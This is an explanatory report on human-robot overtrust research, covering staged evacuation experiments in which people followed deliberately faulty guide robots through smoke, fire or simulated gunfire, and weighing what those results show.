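# Overtrust in faulty robots: following their instructions in emergencies and complying with odd requests

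## What it means to trust a robot too much

Overtrust in a robot means relying on it more than its real abilities or the real risks justify. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied it mostly by staging situations in which a robot gives someone directions or asks for something. People often follow a robot even when they have just watched it fail. In a mock fire in 2016, participants let a robot direct them away from the way they had come in, although it had led many of them astray shortly before. In other experiments, people carried out an erratic robot's requests to damage property or look into someone's private affairs.

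### Where the research came from

People worried about relying too much on machines before these robots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of decades of work on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems, opens with accidents that involved such reliance. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Following Parasuraman and Riley, who drew the distinction in 1997, they call relying too much on automation misuse and rejecting helpful automation disuse.

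In *Overtrusting robots* (2021), Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues discuss overtrust alongside two related ideas from the same literature. Automation bias is the belief that a technology is more capable than it is, and complacency is a lapse in monitoring it. Aroyo and colleagues also note that robot researchers took up overtrust only recently, about two decades after automation researchers defined it.

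The other source was a plan for fire safety. Fire alarms only make noise, exit signs don't move, and firefighters take time to arrive and risk their lives inside. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (2012), Robinette and Howard proposed robots that would wait in a building, switch on when an evacuation began and lead people out. They worried that people might not follow. They gave one design red stripes and a fire department logo to encourage trust, and tested two designs on 15 volunteers in a simulated shopping mall. Each volunteer went through six fires with a robot and one without. All of them followed the robot at least twice, and five followed it every time. One volunteer thought one of the robots was faster and therefore more trustworthy, though both ran the same program.

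That remark led to an early warning a year later, when Robinette, Wagner and Howard's *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* (2013) listed the kinds of evacuee that a guide robot would have to handle. Most would not follow the robot: parents searching for a child, people who suspected a trick, people certain of their own route. But the list also included overly trusting people, who underestimate the risk of following the robot.

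### Trust, compliance and overtrust

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) finds that researchers still do not agree on a definition of trust, either between people or in robots. The most common starting point is Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine lead to an attitude towards it, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own skill can also affect whether someone relies on the machine.

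The roboticist Alan Wagner adapted this definition for the evacuation studies. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines trust as the belief, held by someone who has taken a risk by depending on another agent, that the agent will act to reduce that risk. Wagner and his colleagues prefer "risk" to "vulnerability" because a program can calculate risk, and "belief" to "attitude" because game theory already treats beliefs as evidence about what another party will probably do. The rest of this report uses "trust" in this sense.

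The definition applies only under certain conditions. In a fire, for example, the evacuee must choose whether to follow the robot before knowing whether it will find the exit. The quality of the robot's guidance must matter to an evacuee who follows it but make little difference to one who leaves alone. Being led to safety must be better than searching alone, which must be better than being led astray. Wagner and colleagues add that the evacuee must think good guidance sufficiently likely and see that there is an alternative.

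One study tested whether ordinary people recognise situations that meet the definition's conditions for trust by giving 128 online participants short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way out. When a story met the conditions, participants said it involved trust in 93% of their answers. When a story broke at least one condition, only 66% of their answers matched the prediction that it did not involve trust. People evidently use the word more loosely than the definition does, which matters when an experimenter simply asks them whether they trusted a robot.

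Compliance means doing what the robot asks, whatever one believes about it. People may comply out of politeness, boredom or curiosity. Reliance is narrower, because it means letting the outcome depend on the robot. A person who throws away a stranger's letter because a robot said so has complied, but it is hard to say what they relied on the robot for.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's abilities, and they define overtrust as trust that exceeds those abilities. Modest trust in a useless robot may therefore be overtrust, although strong trust in a very capable one is not. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is, since someone may trust a machine for one function but not another, or adjust their trust from moment to moment as it performs well or badly. A person who sees a robot fail to find a meeting room learns something about its navigation,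 but could suppose that it handles fires with a separate and better system. Whether that person overtrusts the robot depends on whether it has such a system.

### When it is reasonable to follow

Wagner and colleagues calculate the risk of a trusting act in the usual way. They multiply the loss that the person would suffer if the other party failed by the probability of that failure, and add up the results if there are several possible losses. In their framework the person then compares the total with a personal tolerance for risk. Somebody standing in a smoky corridor has to go somewhere, however, so a comparison with the alternative is more useful for judging the decision. Following the robot is reasonable when:

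(chance that the robot is wrong) × (loss if it is) < (chance that one's own choice is wrong) × (loss if it is)

Suppose a robot points left and an exit sign points right. The robot is wrong 30% of the time, and the sign is wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because fire has blocked the exit. Following either one when it is wrong causes 20 units of harm. The table shows the correct calculation and how three people might get it wrong. All the numbers are invented.

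| What the person believes | Risk of following the robot | Risk of following the sign | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 0.30 × 20 = 6 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | Sign |
| The robot is hardly ever wrong | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | Robot |
| If the robot is wrong, one can easily turn back | 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | Robot |
| The fire is minor or only a drill | 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 | Sign, narrowly |

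The group behind the evacuation experiments distinguishes two routes to overtrust. One is misjudging the robot's abilities or intentions. The person in the second row thinks that the robot knows the building, or that nobody would build a robot that leads people the wrong way, and so greatly underestimates the chance of error. The other is misjudging the risk in the situation, as the people in the last two rows do. A person can make both mistakes at once. *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2014) contains an earlier version of this distinction, between the danger people perceive around them, from smoke or alarms, and the danger they perceive in the robot, from its looks and behaviour.

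The last row differs from the others because the person thinks the whole emergency is trivial. That belief shrinks the loss from either choice by the same proportion, so following the sign is still better, but by only 0.4 units instead of 4. A little curiosity, or reluctance to snub a robot that is waving its arms, could outweigh that difference. The person would then rely on the robot more than the real danger justifies, without overestimating the robot. Lee and See's definition, which compares trust only with the system's capabilities, would not cover this case.

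The rule also shows that following a robot after a mistake can be reasonable. In their 2013 paper, Robinette and colleagues assigned illustrative losses of 0 to a safe escort, 5 to searching alone and 20 to bad guidance. With those values, an evacuee does better to follow the robot if the chance of bad guidance is below one in four. A robot that goes wrong one time in five would still be worth following if the person had no better source of directions. To call a decision overtrust, then, an experimenter needs to know how badly the robot had performed, what else the person could have done and how good that option was.

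### Why following does not prove trust

A person who follows a robot may appear to trust it when they simply saw no other way to go. Wagner and colleagues consider this an important confound. By their definition, a person who never notices an alternative has not made a trusting decision. Even someone who does notice one may feel that social pressure leaves no real choice.

For this reason, some researchers record both what participants do and what they report about their trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which deals with people who take advice from AI systems, also treats trust as a subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour. It warns that more trust does not necessarily bring more reliance.

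Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, compared a behavioural measure of trust with self-reports. Online participants had to find their way out of two simulated mazes, and before each they chose whether to use a guide robot. The behavioural measure was their second choice, which they made after seeing the robot at work. After each maze, a survey asked whether they had trusted the robot when they made their decision. They could agree, disagree or answer that trust had not been involved. The researchers added the third answer because some people in pilot studies felt that disagreeing meant declaring active distrust.

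They expected the two measures, use of the robot and self-reported trust, to agree in situations that required trust. A person who used the robot without reporting trust probably had another motive, such as the novelty of following a robot. A person who reported trust but did not use the robot might have given the answer that seemed socially desirable.

In the first version of the experiment, which paid a one-dollar bonus for a quick exit, participants' choices did not always match the trust they reported. Sixty participants had used a robot that either wandered before finding the exit or stopped somewhere else. Forty-two of them chose it again for the second maze, and 20 of those 42 did not report trusting it. Twelve of the 20 said they were curious, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. Conversely, two people whose robot had gone straight to the exit said they trusted it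 but turned it down because they wanted to try the maze themselves. The researchers attributed such cases to social desirability, but that hardly explains these two.

A second version replaced the bonus with a simulated emergency in which participants "survived" only if they got out in time. Their choices and reports matched much better in this version, with a correlation of 0.75 in the second maze, compared with 0.42 in the bonus version (1 is a perfect correlation). Robinette and colleagues concluded that a small sum of money, though common in experiments on trust, may be a poor stand-in for risk. A participant with little to lose can follow a robot for fun, and this will register as trust in the behavioural measure.

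Self-reports are also an imperfect measure of trust, because participants usually give them after acting and may infer from having followed the robot that they must have trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that this happened in the 2016 mock fire. When self-reports match behaviour, the match may therefore reflect either trust that guided the decision or an explanation the participant formed afterwards. Many people in that experiment also reported that they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot, so Wagner and colleagues leave open whether trust played any part in what they did.

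## Following a faulty guide robot out of a smoke-filled building

The mock fire took place in a building at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and none of the participants knew it was coming. Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency minutes after it had guided them badly. Paul Robinette, who ran the study for a doctorate, expected that they would not. The group's earlier experiments had used simulated buildings on a computer screen. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, reported that people in these experiments could lose much of their trust in a robot after even one mistake.

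### How the researchers staged the fire

Most participants were college students with some tie to Georgia Tech. Each received $10, Wagner said in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a later talk about the project. The cover story was a reading test in which participants would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reported that the researchers also told participants they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. So participants had some reason to think from the start that its guidance was unproven.

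The robot was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). It had a red base with four wheels, a sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms that held lighted wands. The group chose the arms after design studies with 368 people, in which it found that several arms made a robot's directions clear but movement alone did not. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so its mistakes were planned.

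The main study had 26 participants. The robot gave 13 of them efficient guidance, leading them straight to the conference room. It gave the other 13 circuitous guidance, leading them into the wrong room and driving in a circle twice before going to the right one. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each participant then sat in the conference room with the door closed, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

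The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot. The robot's sign, dark until then, was now lit, and its arms pointed towards the back of the building. The door that way had no exit sign, and participants did not know about it. The door they had come in by was in the other direction. It had an exit sign, and an experimenter was waiting there. Both groups faced the same emergency, so any difference in how often they followed the robot would have reflected what they had seen it do a few minutes earlier.

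### All 26 followed

All 13 people who had seen efficient guidance took the robot's route, as did all 13 who had seen circuitous guidance.

Engadget reported that 30 people began the main study. The count of 26 omits two who never left the conference room and two more whom the researchers excluded. The two who stayed in the room did not exactly refuse the robot's directions and may not have seen them, but the robot still failed to get them out. If they count, 26 of 28 people followed the robot, or 93%.

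Some press accounts also overstated the result. Computerworld, for example, wrote that all 26 participants had seen the robot enter the wrong room. Only half had, and 13 people is a small group from which to conclude that mistakes make no difference. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it perform that badly, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in 18 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). If half of all people would refuse, this would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. The experiment therefore rules out the collapse in following that Robinette had expected, but not a modest decline.

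When asked afterwards, participants said that they had trusted the robot. Larson writes in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots*, a news report based partly on an interview with Robinette, that participants mentioned the sign on the robot's side and described the robot as an authority figure. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, though Wagner also reports a noticeable change in their confusion ratings. Robinette and the other researchers offered explanations besides trust: participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment.

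### A broken robot, an immobilised robot and a dark room

Nobody had stopped following the robot because of its roundabout route, so the researchers tested worse failures in three small exploratory conditions. These added 16 participants, for a total of 42.

In the first condition, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. All five people in this condition still followed it when the alarm went off. This looks like the most striking result of the experiment because participants had been told that the robot was faulty, but they could reasonably have supposed that somebody had repaired it. They had just seen a member of staff take charge of the problem, and the robot reappeared a little later with its lights on and its arms pointing.

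Another five people met what Wagner calls the immobilised robot. This seems to be the test in which, according to Engadget, the robot simulated a breakdown during the fire. Four of the five still went the way it indicated, a count obtained by subtraction. Robinette said in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), a radio interview, that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. The other conditions account for 33 of the 37, which leaves four for this one.

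In the last condition, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in and no visible exit. Two went in, two stayed beside the robot, and two walked to the front door, where they asked the experimenter what was going on.

| Condition | People | Took the robot's route | Stayed by the robot | Went to the front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient guidance | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
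| Circuitous guidance | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot declared broken | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The 2016 paper summarises the dark-room result by noting that most people did not choose to leave safely by the way they had come in. That is correct, since four of the six did not, but it groups two people who obeyed the robot with two who stayed beside it without obeying. The second pair may have been waiting for a better instruction or for a person to arrive. In a real fire they would also have been in danger, though not because they had done what the robot told them.

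All 26 people followed the robot in the main study, but only two out of six did in the dark-room condition, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance even with such a small group. If people had been equally likely to disregard the robot in both situations, the chance that all four who did so would be among the six in the dark-room condition is about 1 in 2,400. The group is too small to give a precise estimate of how many people in general would walk into such a room, since two out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

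All five people who did not follow the robot had seen it go wrong during the emergency. None of the 18 whose robot had failed only beforehand, through circuitous guidance or an announced breakdown, went another way. Robinette and colleagues wrote that errors during the emergency were the only way they found to persuade people not to follow. They concluded that a robot in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when it is malfunctioning. In the broken-robot condition, an experimenter stated outright that the robot had malfunctioned, and all five people still followed it a few minutes later. This suggests that it is hard to warn people effectively, and that a warning would probably have to come while they are deciding which way to go.

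### Was it sensible to follow?

Soon after Georgia Tech announced the results, Schneier (2016) summarized the experiment in a security blog post, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, and readers questioned whether participants had made a mistake at all. One reader, David E., commented that the researchers had put smoke between the participants and the door they had come in by. People learn all their lives to keep out of smoke and take the nearest clear exit, so on this view the robot was pointing where a careful person would have gone anyway.

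A related objection is that the robot's earlier mistakes were weak evidence that it would take people somewhere with no way out. Another reader, Ernie Van Meter, imagined an alcoholic uncle who lies compulsively. His guests wouldn't generally take his advice, but they would go if he shouted that there was a fire and everyone should go out the back. The robot had wasted participants' time but had not led them into danger, and in the circuitous condition it did eventually reach the conference room.

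The rule for reasonable following makes these objections more precise. In the earlier invented example, where either error caused 20 units of harm, the exit sign was the better choice because its risk was 2 and the robot's was 6. Smoke in the corridor raises the sign's risk. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that fire blocks the way to the front door, going there carries a risk of 0.40 × 20 = 8, so following the same unreliable robot is better. If the robot usually fails by taking a detour rather than leading people to a dead end, its errors also do less harm, which strengthens the case for following it.

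Other readers defended the researchers. One, who signed as boog, argued that guiding people is essentially the same task with or without an emergency, so a robot that cannot find a conference room in a quiet building gives people no reason to trust it to find an exit in a smoky one. Another reader, Daniel, had already argued that the robot's failure at escorting people to meetings proved little, because its sign described it as an emergency guide and escorting was not its main job. The sign also lit up only when the alarm went off, and a participant could have taken this to mean that the robot had switched to the function it was built for.

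The argument about smoke depends on where the smoke was, and the published accounts differ. Georgia Tech says it was in the hallway participants had used to enter the building, which fits David E.'s complaint. Engadget says the robot's route led through the smoke. If people had to walk through smoke whichever way they went, avoiding it would not have been a reason to prefer the back door.

The smoke may also have affected the result by limiting what people could see. A reader called Roger, who had been through a similar evacuation exercise, judged from the video that people could see only a couple of feet ahead and that the robot's lamps left the walls in darkness. A person in an unfamiliar building, after a confusing walk to the conference room, might have followed the robot because they could see nothing else, rather than because they trusted it. Disorientation from the walk cannot explain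 the whole result, because the 13 people whom the robot had taken straight to the conference room all followed it too. But it could have worked against the purpose of the circuitous condition, since being led into a wrong room and round in circles gives a person a reason to doubt the robot but also makes the way out harder to remember.

Roger also noticed that one young man in the video followed the robot as it drove in tight circles before the emergency, although he can hardly have believed that this was the way to the conference room. If participants thought their task was to follow the robot, some may simply have kept following it after the alarm.

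Three people from the exploratory conditions walked to the front door, so the smoke did not make it unreachable. No group faced the same smoke without a robot, so nobody knows how many of the 42 participants would have gone to the front door on their own. Wagner cites a 2005 finding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in by, so the robot probably changed what at least some people did. But we can't tell from this general tendency how many people would walk through smoke towards a familiar door.

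The objection is a good one for the main study. A participant who had seen a slow robot and then a corridor full of smoke could defend the decision to follow, so the 100% following rate alone does not establish overtrust. The objection is weaker for the dark room. Smoke near the front door is a reason to look for another exit, but not to climb past furniture into an unlit room that does not appear to have one. The clearest evidence of overtrust in this experiment therefore comes from the two people who went in. They relied on the robot against the evidence in front of them, unless they thought the whole thing was an exercise. The other four did not go in, which gives the objection some support, since it shows that most people stopped obeying once the robot's advice was visibly bad.

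### Later evacuations with physical robots

Few researchers have run this kind of experiment with a real robot in a real building. In 2021, Wagner knew of only one such test outside his own group (*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*). Boukas and colleagues published it in 2015, before the Georgia Tech experiment. Their robot shortened a simulated evacuation, but only about 12% of the evacuees followed its guidance.

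That is far below 100%. Boukas and colleagues studied how crowds move, and a person in a crowd can follow other people instead of a robot, whereas the Georgia Tech participants met the robot one at a time. This may explain some of the gap, though the two experiments probably differed in many other ways. The comparison shows that people do not follow every robot in every evacuation.

Wagner argues that evacuation research needs physical experiments because people in a real emergency may not behave as they do in a simulation or a calm laboratory. By then he had moved to Pennsylvania State University, where his group was comparing ways for robots to guide people. In "shepherding", one robot accompanies evacuees to an exit. In a "handoff", several robots stand at junctions, and each directs people to the next robot. Handoffs suit slow robots because they don't have to keep up with anyone, but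 evacuees may get lost between robots.

The largest physical study came out of this work. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while people were taking part in what seemed to be another experiment. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. The study compared the two methods of guidance with 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and 95.28% of participants followed. That percentage probably leaves out a few participants, because it matches 101 out of 106 but no whole number out of 112. People waited about as long before setting off in every condition, but they got out faster when several robots shared the work.

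*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, describes the procedure in more detail. It concentrates on 14 people whom a single robot shepherded one at a time. They were aged 20 to 65, with an average of 28.5, and received $50 each. An experimenter introduced each participant to the robot at the entrance to the floor and then left. The remotely controlled robot led the participant to a room and gestured towards a desk, where the participant sat down to read a paper.

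After four minutes the researchers set off the smoke alarms. The robot, which had stayed in the room, turned to the door and gestured for the participant to leave, then headed for the more distant of two exits. The participant had arrived through the nearer one. Both had exit signs, and the researchers gave participants no reason to prefer either. Twelve of the 14 participants followed the robot.

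The robot in the Penn State study made no mistakes. It took people where it was supposed to, and the alarm went off a few minutes later. The 95% figure therefore measures how readily people follow a guide robot that has given them no reason to doubt it. It should be compared with the 13 people at Georgia Tech who saw efficient guidance, all of whom also followed the robot. It is a mistake to cite the Penn State study as further evidence that people obey faulty robots.

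Nayyar and colleagues used alarms but no artificial smoke, so participants had no visible reason to avoid the door they had come in by. Nearly all of them still followed the robot on a longer walk to an exit they did not know. People will evidently follow a robot away from a familiar door even without smoke, which makes it less likely that smoke alone produced the result at Georgia Tech.

Even so, following the robot was a fairly safe choice at Penn State. It had worked well, its exit had a sign, and with no fire in sight the detour seemed to add only a little time. The 13 people in the circuitous condition at Georgia Tech had a robot with a poor record, but the smoke gave them a reason to follow it. Neither experiment tested whether people would follow a robot that had just failed when a familiar exit was clear, the situation in which following would be hardest to justify.

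## Virtual reality fires and shootings in which the robot leads people towards danger

Colin Holbrook's laboratory at the University of California, Merced, and Wagner's group at Penn State built a virtual reality simulation to test a case that the physical evacuations had not settled, in which a robot that has just made mistakes leads people away from an exit they can plainly see. In late 2026, UC Merced researchers reported that 59% of participants had followed such a robot past safety and towards fire or gunfire.

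Holbrook studied human decision-making before turning to robots. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of the laboratory, the change came after briefings on research funded by the US Air Force. Plans for swarms of autonomous drones with a human operator "in the loop" alarmed Holbrook, who thought most researchers were asking how to make people trust robots more when people might already trust them too much.

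### Why the researchers turned to simulation

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explained in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that physical evacuations are difficult and costly to run. They wanted to know how people's attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and the robot's appearance affect whether people follow it. Each question needs its own groups of participants, and the exploratory conditions at Georgia Tech had only five or six people each.

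A staged emergency also has to be frightening without being dangerous. Wagner and colleagues argue that the fight-or-flight response strongly influences people's decisions in an emergency, and that it starts only when they believe they may be in danger. Researchers may therefore learn little about real emergencies from an unconvincing one. But participants in a convincing one may panic and hurt themselves, and researchers first have to persuade an ethics board that this will not happen.

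Safety also limits how bad the robot's advice can be when experiments take place in real buildings. The robot can point people to a dark room, but researchers cannot let it lead anyone into flames or towards a gunman.

A headset can also record what people do moment by moment. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 workshop paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, lists measurements of how far participants stay from the robot, where they look, how wide their pupils are and how hard they grip the controllers. The researchers wanted to know whether fear narrows people's attention so much that they miss exit signs. The Georgia Tech researchers had relied solely on participants' own reports of whether they noticed the exit sign.

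### A campus tour that turns into an emergency

The procedure in the 2023 paper begins with a physical robot in the laboratory. Participants believe they will tour possible new campus buildings with a robot guide and give feedback. The robot explains that it will accompany them into the simulation and that its software is separate from the program that chooses buildings and events at random. Without that second statement, participants could reasonably suppose that the robot knew what was about to happen. The research assistants mention that the events could include life-threatening emergencies, but participants don't know whether or when one will occur.

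Each participant sits in a swivel chair and wears shoe attachments that let them walk through the virtual world by sliding their feet. When they put on the headset, they see a copy of the room, with the same furniture and the robot in its real position. The robot then leads them to a lift in a part of the laboratory they have never seen, and the lift takes them to the first building.

Nothing bad happens there. Simulated students chat and walk about while the robot gives a short tour. It then tells the participants that they can go anywhere and handle any object they find, and it follows them for two minutes while they explore. It explains that they can leave by any exit they see, then asks them to choose one and lead the way out. Holbrook and colleagues consider this practice essential for ruling out the possibility that people later follow the robot because they think the simulation requires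 it or don't realise that the exits work.

In the second building, the robot takes two wrong turns and acknowledges its confusion. It then brings the participant to a room where they use a tablet to rate how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seems. A few seconds later, they hear shots and screams. The gunman kills one of the simulated people in front of them, and a nearby window shatters. The participant can hide behind a large whiteboard in the room, and several people escape through nearby exits.

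In the baseline condition, the robot then announces an emergency, says that it will power down and stops moving. In the other two conditions, the robot, humanoid in one and plainer in the other, asks the participant to follow it. It advises them to hide when they could escape, and eventually tries to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman. Holbrook and colleagues measure overtrust by how much participants comply with this advice.

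The 2022 version also included a fire. As smoke spread quickly through the building and simulated people collapsed, the robot led the participant away from clearly marked exits. The humanoid at that stage was RoboThespian, a commercial robot, and the plainer robot was Emergie, a small mobile base with arms.

No version of the simulation puts participants in real danger, so they lose little by following bad advice. In 2023 the researchers were adding a full-body suit with 90 channels of electrical stimulation, so that a virtual injury would cause real pain.

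### What happened in the 2026 study

The UC Merced team published its results in *Computers in Human Behavior*. *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an experiment very similar to the 2023 design, with about 300 university students and both a fire and a shooting. The virtual laboratory reproduced the real one down to a red stapler on the desk. During the fire, a device around the participant's neck released the smell of smoke, and a heater blew warm air. During the shooting, participants heard breaking glass and screams that the researchers had recorded themselves.

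The robot lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, it told participants to follow it, and 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* also gives the share as nearly three in five.

| What the robot did in the emergency | Share who went towards danger |
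|---|---|
| Humanoid robot told people to follow | 69% |
| Plainer robot told people to follow | 49% |
| Both guiding robots together | 59% |
| Robot shut down | 0% (everyone fled or hid) |

The overall figure is exactly halfway between the two robots' figures, so it seems to cover only people whose robot kept guiding them, in two groups of about equal size.

The last row shows what people did in the same emergency without a guide, which the Georgia Tech experiment did not test. In the 2023 design these were separate participants, whose robot shut down as soon as the emergency began. If the 2026 study kept that arrangement, the comparison is strong evidence that the robot's guidance caused people to walk into danger, because nobody went that way without it. The press accounts leave some doubt, however, because 홍 writes only that everyone fled or hid once the robot's power went off. If these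 people had already been following the robot, the result would mean that they were quick to save themselves when the guidance stopped, and they would be a weaker control.

홍 also takes this result as a sign that participants did not treat the emergency as a game. The result shows that they understood the situation and knew how to respond. But people playing a video game also run away from gunfire, and they may follow a character into danger to see what happens next. The shutdown condition can't show whether participants forgot for a moment that the fire was virtual or were playing along.

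The experiment also can't show how much the robot's mistakes mattered. That would require another group whose robot guided them perfectly before leading them towards the danger, and neither the 2023 design nor the press accounts mention one. The two wrong turns may have reduced the share of people who followed the robot from, say, 80% to 59%, or they may have made no difference. The experiment shows that many people follow a robot after it has made and admitted mistakes, but not that the mistakes had no effect.

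The 20-point gap between the two robots is probably not due to chance. If the researchers divided 300 participants equally among three conditions, about 100 people met each robot, and the gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 33 points. The humanoid could therefore have made a small or a very large difference. About half of the people with the plainer robot still followed it, so a humanlike body was not necessary.

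Participants who liked the robot were also more likely to follow it into danger. In the 2023 procedure, people rated the robot twice before the emergency, the second time just after seeing it get lost. If the researchers used those ratings, the decision to follow the robot cannot have influenced them, as it could have influenced the self-reports after the Georgia Tech fire. This is still only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to like or dislike the robot. Agreeable people might both give higher ratings and do as they are told.

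This result avoids the main objection to treating the Georgia Tech fire as evidence of overtrust, which is that smoke gave people a reason to avoid the door they knew. Here the robot led participants towards the danger and away from a usable exit. Suppose again that either error causes 20 units of harm. If a nearby exit has a 5% chance of being unsafe, using it carries a risk of 0.05 × 20 = 1. A robot heading for visible flames might have a 90% chance of being wrong, so following it carries a risk of 0.90 × 20 = 18. To judge the robot's route safer, a participant would have to believe strongly that it knew something they didn't, even though it had just admitted to getting lost twice.

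Following the robot towards danger is clearer evidence of overtrust in the fire than in the shooting. People can see where flames are, but a gunman moves, and someone who hears shots in an unfamiliar building may not know which direction is safe. The 59% figure combines the two emergencies, so it does not show whether people were more willing to follow the robot towards one than the other.

### Do people behave the same way in a real building?

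Simulations call for particular caution in this field because people in Robinette's earlier virtual experiments did not follow a faulty robot, but people in the physical fire did. *The Development of Overtrust* points out this difference and suggests that feeling in actual danger may increase overtrust. A headset with heat and the smell of smoke is much more immersive than the computer screen used in the virtual experiments, but researchers still have to check that it brings behaviour closer to that in a real emergency.

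*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports the first direct comparison of how people respond to a robot's emergency guidance in virtual reality and in the physical world. The researchers registered their plan in advance and reproduced an earlier physical evacuation in a matching virtual environment. In both versions, a participant followed a robot to a location and was reading an article when a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to guide them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar ones were nearby.

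People's choice of exit, the time they took to get out and their trust in the robot were closely matched in the two environments. This supports the method, because it suggests that wearing a headset does not in itself make people ignore a guide robot or obey it much more readily.

The choice of emergency also limits the comparison. The procedure resembles the physical evacuations at Penn State, in which the robot worked properly and about 95% of people followed it. If following was similarly common in the validation study, the results from the two environments could match closely because nearly everyone did the same thing in both. An emergency that divided people, as in the 2026 study, would be a more demanding test, because a small change in how real the danger felt could then change many decisions.

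The researchers also used data from virtual reality to build models of how evacuees move, which predicted people's positions in the physical building with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. Nayyar and colleagues had previously built such models from video of the 14 people in their physical evacuation. They tested those models by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data, checking its predictions against the rest and repeating this with different parts. The 0.42-centimetre error is impressively small, but it probably refers to predictions only a moment ahead, since a walking person covers that distance in a few thousandths of a second. Such a model can help a robot keep pace with an evacuee, but its accuracy has little bearing on whether people will choose to follow the robot.

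An alarm during a reading task is very different from a gunman in the corridor. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in 2023 that participants took the simulated shooting seriously and acted much as people under threat had in physical experiments with robots. But no physical experiment has exposed people to a shooting or led them towards a fire, so those parts of the simulation can't be compared directly with physical results. The validation study makes it more plausible, but does not show, that the 59% would carry over to a real building.

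### Why 59% followed here and everyone followed in 2016

Only 13 people at Georgia Tech had seen circuitous guidance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true following rate had been 59%, the probability of all 13 following the robot would have been about 1 in 1,000 (0.59^13 ≈ 0.001). The plainer robot is probably more like Georgia Tech's wheeled machine, and at its rate of 49% the probability would have been about 1 in 10,000.

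Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Some details of the virtual reality procedure in the table come from the 2023 design.

| | Georgia Tech, 2016 | UC Merced, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robot led | Towards an unmarked back door, with no visible danger there | Past safety, towards fire or gunfire |
| Earlier mistakes | Entered a wrong room and drove in circles | Lost its way twice and admitted it |
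| Participants | 13 who saw the detour, mostly students | About 300 students across the study |
| Setting | A real building with artificial smoke | Virtual reality with smells, heat and recorded sounds |
| Practice at leaving alone | None | Participants chose an exit and led the robot out |
| Other people | An experimenter waited at the front door | Simulated people fled through nearby exits |

Differences between the participants explain little, since both studies relied mainly on students. The robots' mistakes may matter more. Someone led in circles by a robot can suppose that it is avoiding an obstacle or carrying out part of the experiment, but not if the robot admits that it is lost. Yet the admission can also make the robot seem honest, and people might then expect it to tell them if it went wrong again. It is therefore hard to know whether the admission made people more or less willing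 to follow.

Practicing leaving on their own should have made participants less likely to follow the robot, because they learned that the exits worked and that they did not need the robot's permission. The fleeing people gave them another reason not to follow it. At Georgia Tech, the participant had only the robot and an exit sign for guidance.

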